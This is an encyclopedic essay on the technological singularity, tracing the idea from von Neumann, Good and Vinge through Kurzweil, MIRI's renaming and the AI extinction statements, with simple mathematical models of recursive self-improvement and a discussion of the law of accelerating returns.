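# The technological singularity in public debate: fantasy, threat or opportunity

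## What "the singularity" means

The technological singularity, usually shortened to "the singularity", is a supposed break in history after which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change faster than people can understand or control it. That intelligence might belong to machines, or to people who have used technology to enhance their own minds. Writers have welcomed the singularity as an opportunity and feared it as a threat, and many others dismiss it as a fantasy or as a religious belief expressed in technical terms. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

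Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, while superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. An intelligence explosion occurs if this process quickly leaves human intelligence far behind. Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence itself, through drugs, genetic changes, implants or close links with computers. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a function or theory breaks down, often because some quantity becomes infinite, as density does at the centre of a black hole in Einstein's theory of gravity.

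### The first statements

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress and the changes it made to human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam summarised the conversation without quoting von Neumann, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. The sentence comes in a passage about whether people will go on valuing science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

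Ulam and von Neumann would both have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point where a function has no limit, not even an infinite one. A page later, Ulam likened von Neumann's political forecasts to "analytic continuation", a way of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam may not have intended to connect the two terms, but the connection fits how later writers used "singularity".

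Von Neumann had thought about machines that build machines. In a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes his 1949 description of a critical level of complexity. Automata below this level can only produce simpler automata, while each one above it can produce others more complex and more capable than itself, a process that "can become explosive". Muehlhauser judged that this came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

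The British statistician I. J. Good developed that idea over several years. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with no more innate intelligence than a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one that matched a human baby, and then a little more on a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science.

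The version that nearly everyone cites came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

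This argument relies heavily on its definition. If the machine surpasses people at everything, it also surpasses them at designing machines, but the later improvements need not be large or quick. If the second machine were 10 per cent better than the first, the third 1 per cent better than the second, the fourth 0.1 per cent better than the third, and so on for ever, the total gain would stay at a little over 11 per cent. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but his reasoning needs a further premise about the size and timing of the steps.

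Good wrote of an explosion, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, later attached the word "singularity" to minds greater than human. According to an interview reprinted in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982. In a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past, much as nobody can see into the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He was worried partly as a writer, because he thought nobody could any longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

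Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, set the idea out at length. The singularity is there a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and its cause is the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. Vinge, who expected this between 2005 and 2030, saw four ways in which it might happen:

- engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
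- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity;
- the links between computers and their users become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge explained the expected speed by comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, over generations. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind that speed alone would not produce. He suspected, for example, that a thousand years of thinking by a dog would not add up to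 any human insight.

Vinge distinguished this idea of the singularity from von Neumann's. Von Neumann had in mind ordinary technical progress becoming too advanced to follow, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhumanity, Vinge argued, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Vinge left the pace of the transition open. Notes from 2003, included in the essay's reprint in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), contrast a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, with a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or perhaps more than a century.

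### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that advances in technology speed up further advances. People expect the future to bring only as much change as their own past did, so they underestimate it. In its strong form, the claim is that technical change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

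Yudkowsky named Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light can escape. In this view, all progress so far has come from human brains, and the future will be different in kind once technology improves on those brains. A stronger version of the claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter intelligence will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, to know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would move next, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

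The third school, the intelligence explosion, is the view of Good and Yudkowsky. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this view, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far beyond human level before it reaches physical limits.

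Any of these can hold without the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries with ordinary people doing all the inventing, and von Neumann's remark requires nothing more. A horizon does not require an explosion. If engineers built one machine far cleverer than any person, people would be unable to foresee what it would do, even if nobody, including the machine, ever managed to build a better one. An explosion could come after decades of stagnation if someone found the right design. It need not make everything unpredictable, since a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win. *Models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) makes a further distinction, listing the mere emergence of superintelligence separately from the intelligence explosion.

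Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support each other while the strong ones tend to clash. Anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. Vinge's view rules out such a forecast, and Good's implies that progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Vinge's and Good's strong claims also conflict, because "the ascent will continue to the limits of physics" is a forecast about minds that supposedly nobody can forecast. An argument for one of the three is therefore poor evidence for all of them together, and refuting one does not refute the other two.

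### When improvement explodes and when it does not

Whether a loop of self-improvement runs away depends on how long each round takes, and a simple sum shows how. Suppose that some measure of ability takes 2 years to double, and that each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the last. The doublings then take 2, 2*r*, 2*r*², 2*r*³ years and so on. Call the total *T*. Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *T* − *rT* = 2. When *r* is below 1 this yields

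*T* = 2/(1 − *r*) years.

Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time. When *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| *r* | Years to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Years to a millionfold gain (20 doublings) | Years for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | no end date: ordinary exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 32 | 115 | no end date: progress slows |

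The first row is the classic case. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once machines of human level do the designing, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time needed for the next: the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Their speed after *t* years, relative to the start, is then 4/(4 − *t*), which is 2 at year two and 4 at year three. At year four the formula divides by zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

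Solomonoff's case assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs *k* times as much work as the last, while the workers still become twice as fast, then *r* is *k*/2. If *k* is 1.8, *r* is 0.9 and the end date is 20 years away, but if *k* is 2.2, *r* is 1.1 and progress slows down. Much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about whether *k* is above or below 2. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in the existing mathematical models even small increasing returns generally lead to radical growth. That growth can still take a long time, since an *r* of 0.99 puts the end date 200 years away.

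*r* may not stay constant, and some delays may not shrink. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three loops by which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest lags, because each round only requires training new models, and the production loop has the longest, because it requires new factories. With any fixed minimum delay, the formula no longer gives an end date. If a doubling can never take less than a month, growth is at most exponential, although twelve doublings would still multiply ability by 4,096 in a year. Ability also cannot become infinite, because of physical limits, so the formula must fail by the date it gives. Chalmers accepted that there are such limits, but replied that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them, so the process could go far beyond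 human intelligence before it stalled.

The sum also treats ability as one number, whereas Chalmers separates speed from intelligence. Machines could become ever faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". The loose sense is rapid change with unpredictable results, the strict sense is the infinite case, and the core sense is Good's loop, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

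### Machines or enhanced humans

Some later scholars tried to reunite the meanings. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the overview chapter of a collection of essays by believers and critics, defined the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. This definition is broad enough to include much of ordinary history. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, used a stricter definition that required all three of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it takes hours or decades. Superintelligence, in Eden's account, means minds so far above ours that IQ and similar measures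 lose their meaning.

Eden held that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition helps show where people disagree. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale the step need not matter more than earlier leaps in complexity. Eden also took von Neumann's remark, which gave the singularity its name, as the canonical statement of discontinuity. But as Ulam reported it, the remark does not mention superintelligence, so it does not meet Eden's definition.

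Eden also distinguished two scenarios by whose intelligence is involved. In one, machines become superintelligent and, without precautions, turn into one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and their descendants escape disease, ageing and hunger. Eden argued that because the same word covers both, people who dread the singularity and people who hope for it can seem to be discussing the same event when they are not, which has caused "endless confusion".

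The distinction is older than Eden's report. In 1962 Good wrote that if machine intelligence had a limit, the main hope of an explosion would lie with "specially bred men and women", and Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely an easier route than AI. Machine intelligence alone has raised both hope and fear, so the two do not divide between the scenarios as neatly as Eden suggested. Writing only about machines in 1959, Good named Utopia and human extermination as the two possible results, and Chalmers expected an explosion of machine intelligence to bring either a cure for all known diseases or an end to the human race. The scenarios can also overlap. The second of Vinge's four routes, in which a computer network wakes up together with its users, belongs to both.

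## How the idea reached the public, from 1993 to 2025

Some of the keenest readers of the paper Vinge presented to the NASA symposium in 1993 were the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists centred on California. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, and the Extropians had been debating how to do this on an email list since the early 1990s. One of them, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, had coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. Others later used the word for someone who worked to bring the singularity about and make it go well, which turned a belief about the future into a cause that could have members, donors and an institute.

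The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to test a single claim properly. To get better criticism, he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Those he invited included I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, but the 13 who replied were mostly science-fiction writers and transhumanists. Vinge answered them all, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians' list.

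Vinge noticed that most audiences doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, whereas these commentators more often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Some also disliked the word "singularity". Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, found at least three separate ideas behind it and thought that making unpredictability part of the definition created "a mental block". Peter McCluskey hoped it was not too late to rename the idea, and proposed "the transcendence". Vinge conceded that "singularity" wrongly suggested that something would become infinite.

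Hanson had trouble keeping the discussion to Vinge's version. By 11 September he was complaining that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it (quoted in Yudkowsky 1998). Yudkowsky, then 19, saw no problem with this, and wrote in another message in the thread that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that the proper subject was "Earth's Singularity". On 16 September Vinge sent the list a version reduced to two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and the second was that once it existed, further progress would be harder to understand than any past advance. The version that reached the public a few years later relied much more on exponential curves.

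### Spiritual robots and a bestseller

In 1999 Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each published a book predicting that computers would overtake people during the coming century. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, found their scenarios "surrealistic". But national newspapers had reviewed the books, often very favourably, and Hofstadter thought the subject deserved serious public debate. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, the computing pioneer Engelbart (2000) passed on the announcement of a free symposium at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, along with John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had just warned in *Wired* magazine that some of the technologies involved were too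 dangerous to pursue.

According to a transcript on organism.earth, Moravec told Joy that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because people could develop them on a small scale and any company that used them would gain on its competitors. Much of Moravec's talk was about everyday matters, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that would map a house by itself, which he planned for before 2010. Three days after the symposium, Linksvayer (2000) pointed out on the Extropians' list that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain. The audience could hear speakers disagree about whether such machines were desirable and how soon they might come, but not about whether they were possible in principle.

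In the same year Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of a superintelligence, which he expected to be benevolent. Within eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine kind, and he turned to how to design "friendly AI". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The Institute kept its name throughout, even though the name seemed to promote the singularity and the Institute feared a badly handled one.

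Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted that people and machines would merge in 2045, brought the word to a mass readership and changed its usual meaning. Most of these readers understood the singularity as accelerating change, the first of Yudkowsky's three schools. The Singularity Institute ran a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Summit in 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They met the investor Peter Thiel through the Summit, and he became one of the company's first backers.

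In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University, which taught short courses on accelerating technology at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci treats the new university as a sign of how credible the idea had become. By then, sources as different as *Rolling Stone* and US government reports had spread the belief that computers would soon surpass people and that people would move their minds into machines.

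In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a worldwide engineering association, published a special report on the singularity. In the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, executive editor Glenn Zorpette complained of "essentially credulous articles" in the science press. He thought editors who would have been ashamed to print stories about UFOs ran ones about the singularity because its spokesmen had impressive achievements, though usually in other fields. He was most annoyed by the fixation on escaping death, which he thought distracted people from what more powerful computers really would do. He therefore commissioned articles mainly from people who had taken no public position on the singularity, among them neuroscientists, a roboticist and an economist.

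The result was less uniformly hostile than the introduction. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) rejected the whole story as a simple tale about exponential growth. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected machines to become conscious one day, and doubted only that people then alive could upload their minds into them. Zorpette gave the last word to Vinge, who told readers that even if no singularity came, they would have to put up with "singularity enthusiasms" for a long time (quoted in Rough Type's *What we talk about when we talk about singularity*).

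### The AI researchers' verdict

AI researchers gave a collective answer in 2009. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had commissioned a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Margaret Boden. Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were not members.

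After several months of email and telephone discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the link with the 1975 meeting but explained its limits. The biologists had urgently needed rules for a powerful new technique, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the report gives Kurzweil's book and the forthcoming film of it as examples.

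The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It advised researchers to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and to direct attention to nearer problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems. But it also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some panellists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate how likely one was. The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it gives no probabilities and no argument for the sceptical view, so it does little to show whether they were right.

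The attempt to reassure people did not go smoothly. Six panel members and the two chairs were due to present the highlights at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July (IJCAI, 2009). Eleven days later, *The New York Times* reported on the Asilomar meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

The mood among researchers then changed quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had felt no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently. The main reason was that, after more than fifty years of work, machines were starting to see and hear, which gave older planning and reasoning methods real perceptions to work on. Much of this progress came from neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, and Selman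 noted that the field had not predicted it. This was a substantial admission from one of the panel's chairs, because the calm of 2009 had depended partly on slow progress.

### Immortality on the cover, robots on the screen

In 2011, general readers still associated the singularity mainly with living for ever. *Time* magazine's cover of 21 February was titled "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and the magazine welcomed readers to "the Singularity movement" on its contents page. Lev Grossman built the cover article around Kurzweil's life and told readers that the idea sounded like science fiction but was "a serious hypothesis". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that all the magazine's editions worldwide carried the same cover and called it the most mainstream endorsement so far in the popular media. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?*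 (2011) also treated the cover as the moment when a fringe subject became mainstream.

Meanwhile, a few academics tried to organise the close criticism that Hanson had wanted. Eden recounts that he and his colleagues ran sessions on the singularity at philosophy and computing conferences in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, and concluded that a proper debate had not yet taken place. They then asked believers and opponents to write for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, and invited a known critic of each essay to write a short rebuttal, printed after it. Eden thought these rebuttals contributed a great deal. The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). A comment published with it argues that, unlike with climate change, nobody need "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would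 join the work, "mostly for happy reasons".

Eden also described a change in the public's understanding of the word. Films and television series had associated it with hostile machines, and newspapers regularly illustrated articles about AI with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg from *Terminator*. Most contributors to *Singularity Hypotheses* who discussed danger had rejected the idea of a robot uprising and worried instead about machines that were indifferent to people. According to Eden, critics often attacked the films' plots anyway, and sometimes attributed them to authors who had explicitly disowned them.

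### The Singularity Institute changes its name

People who worked on the risks of AI had the most to lose from the word's new associations. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a 2012 post from the Institute on the forum LessWrong, describes a potential supporter who sent the Institute's summary of its mission to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and the Institute's researchers mostly took no view on whether the trend in computer chips would continue. The post also mentions a friend in Britain who never used the word when talking about AI risk, because people there thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

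In the comments on the post, one person reported seeing a prestigious academic dismiss the Institute because of its name. Another said that explaining the difference between the kinds of singularity only made matters worse, because an outsider would hear a doctrinal squabble among people obsessed with technology curves. There were also reasons to keep the name. It attracted clever people who liked thinking about the far future, and the Summit, which used the same word, brought in much of the Institute's income. According to the post, a name change within the next year was very unlikely.

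Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute in December 2012. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. By January 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement, MIRI (2013) reported that researchers it had consulted would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and preferred one as general as a university department's. The new name also suited a turn towards technical research. When the new website opened in February, MIRI described a recent shift away from "movement-building".

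So the rebranding had a commercial cause as well as an intellectual one. The Institute replaced a name that attracted people who already believed in the singularity with one that a sceptical computer scientist could put on a CV. It remained concerned with self-improving machines. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader approved of the change, saying that "Singularity" had almost lost its meaning and that a new name would spare newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

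### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In May 2014 the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in *The Independent*, a British newspaper, warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They started from a new film, *Transcendence*, and mentioned Vinge's "singularity" only in passing. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to "summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The people giving these warnings were far better known than anyone at the Singularity Institute, and they talked about extinction and hardly mentioned immortality.

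Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, provided the intellectual background to much of this. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, describes the book's influence on elite opinion as huge. *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Musk, Bill Gates, Thiel and Sam Altman all endorsed it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, Musk, Hassabis and many leading AI researchers, and Musk gave the organisation $10 million for such research. The letter said the benefits of AI might include the end of disease and poverty, and it asked for work on making AI systems do what people want. It didn't mention the singularity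 or superintelligence, so researchers who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely could sign it too. The AAAI panel had already asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave in 2009.

A year later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. (The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.) The foundation argued that talk of an AI apocalypse would frighten the public and slow useful research. Eden complained that it had called Hawking and Musk "fear-mongering luddites", and noted that the charge would also apply to some of the greatest figures in the history of computer science. The label fitted Musk badly, since he was selling cars with automated driving features and had just helped to found OpenAI to build advanced AI. Eden also complained more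 broadly that such attacks treated the debate as illegitimate and left its arguments unanswered.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and AGI

Bostrom had been unhappy with the word "singularity" since Hanson's symposium. Near the start of *Superintelligence* he said he would use more precise terms, because people used "singularity" in too many senses and it had acquired an almost millenarian air of technological utopia. His main replacement, "superintelligence", named a thing instead of an event. People could define it, ask what it would want and discuss how to control it without accepting any particular growth curve or arrival date.

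In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had also popularised the term "existential risk" for dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The term put AI in the same category as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which governments already took seriously. It also lowered the burden of proof, because people calling for precautions had only to think a catastrophe likely enough to worry about, whereas singularitarians were normally expected to defend a forecast.

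The term "artificial general intelligence" suited people who wanted to build the technology, because it described an engineering goal that a company could put in a business plan and hire people to pursue. Ben Goertzel, Legg and others adopted it in the early 2000s to distinguish their aim from narrow systems that play chess or recognise faces. OpenAI's 2018 charter also gave the goal an economic meaning, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the old embarrassment remained. Fisher and Severini report that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in public debate often treated AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", but that engineers at the big companies pursued it in earnest.

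None of these terms implies a break in history. Fisher and Severini nevertheless argue that mainly the vocabulary changed and that the singularitarians' assumptions survived. Their chief example is Bostrom, who rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasons for expecting superintelligence soon and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that singularitarian ideas had already shaped the experts' answers. In Bostrom's survey with Vincent Müller, only 31 per cent of those they approached replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run themselves.

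That is a good reason to distrust the dates. It weakens the rest of Bostrom's case much less, because an argument about what a superintelligence would do does not depend on when it arrives. Good's feedback loop never depended on Kurzweil's curves either, so some people who stopped using the word "singularity" really did change their argument when they dropped the curves. The charge fits Altman better. Fisher and Severini cite a 2021 essay in which he wrote of "Moore's Law for everything", extending a trend in computer chips to technology in general, much as Kurzweil had done.

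### From the extinction statement to "The Gentle Singularity"

By 2023 the warnings were coming from inside the AI companies. In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks had helped to produce the systems in question. The statement did not explain how extinction might happen, so people who disagreed about intelligence explosions could all sign it.

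Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the developers' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fourteen years earlier, the AAAI panel had advised researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Fisher and Severini object that Guterres made the statement sound like expert consensus, although experts disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be and even about whether it would transform society.

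The next major statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, was more specific in both its wording and its demand. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Its signatories included the neural network pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. "Superintelligence" was a more workable target for a ban than "AI", which includes spam filters, or "the singularity", which refers to a turning point in history. It described one kind of system that companies were trying to build, some of them openly. Meta had set up a division called Superintelligence Labs that summer.

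Altman did not sign this time. In June 2025 he had published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which presented the change as already under way and easier to live with than people had feared. The head of a leading AI company was now using a word that MIRI had dropped in order to be taken seriously. The alternatives had become less useful to him. People argued endlessly about what counted as "AGI", and in August Altman himself told CNBC that he did not find it a very useful term. "Existential risk" was associated with warnings about AI. "Singularity" still suggested enormous change, and adding "gentle" removed the suggestion that it would be sudden.

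## The singularity as an opportunity

Kurzweil made the most detailed argument for a hopeful view of the singularity. He based it on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that the rate of technical progress itself grows exponentially.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the stages of an evolutionary process tend to get shorter because each stage uses the results of the one before. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the new body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil regarded technology as a continuation of this process because people use each generation of tools to make the next. Computer designers, for example, use computers to design faster computers.

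Any particular method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, which gives an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil therefore expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that engineers move to a new method, or paradigm, when the old one nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. Integrated circuits were the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits.

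As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001, so the growth rate had itself grown. To explain this, he assumed that the power of computers is proportional to *W*, the knowledge of how to build them, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. *W* then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

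d*W*/d*t* = *c* e^(*at*) *W*,

where *c* and *a* are constants. Its solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent also grows exponentially. (The formula printed in the essay is a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the assumptions do lead to the faster curve.)

Kurzweil then compared this curve with the brain, which he estimated performs 20 million billion calculations a second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections making 200 calculations a second). By his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains in about 2049. Because growth is so fast, an estimate of the brain that was a hundred times too low would delay the first date by only about six years.

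Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right software, which he expected to get from the brain. He predicted that researchers would scan dead brains slice by slice and, by about 2030, scan living ones from inside, using billions of robots the size of blood cells. He argued that they would not need to copy every connection, because the genome that guides the brain's growth contains only about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive. His best example was a program by the engineer Lloyd Watts that modelled part of the human auditory system and could identify and locate sounds, though this is a long way from a model of thought. Kurzweil also mentioned another route, in which computers would learn to read and then work through all the world's literature, which is closer to how companies built the language models of the 2020s.

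Kurzweil argued that a machine that reached human-level intelligence would soon surpass it, partly because machines can copy what they learn. His team had spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could load the result in seconds. He expected people to merge with such machines rather than be replaced by them. Tiny robots would connect neurons to computers, and a growing share of each person's thinking would take place outside the biological brain. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as the culmination of this merger, after which there would be no distinction between human and machine.

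In his view, people who preferred to remain biological would have little to fear. The new intelligences would seem to be their "transcendent servants", and looking after them would take only a trivial part of the available brainpower. But this predicts how minds much more powerful than human ones would choose to behave, and trends in computing per dollar are not evidence for it.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

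Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Suppose that the rate doubles every decade, and count each whole decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then contains 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

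Just over half of this progress falls in the last decade. The same calculation is consistent with Kurzweil's claim that the first 25 years would bring a century of progress, because the first two decades bring 20 and 40 years of progress, and half of the third decade's 80 adds another 40.

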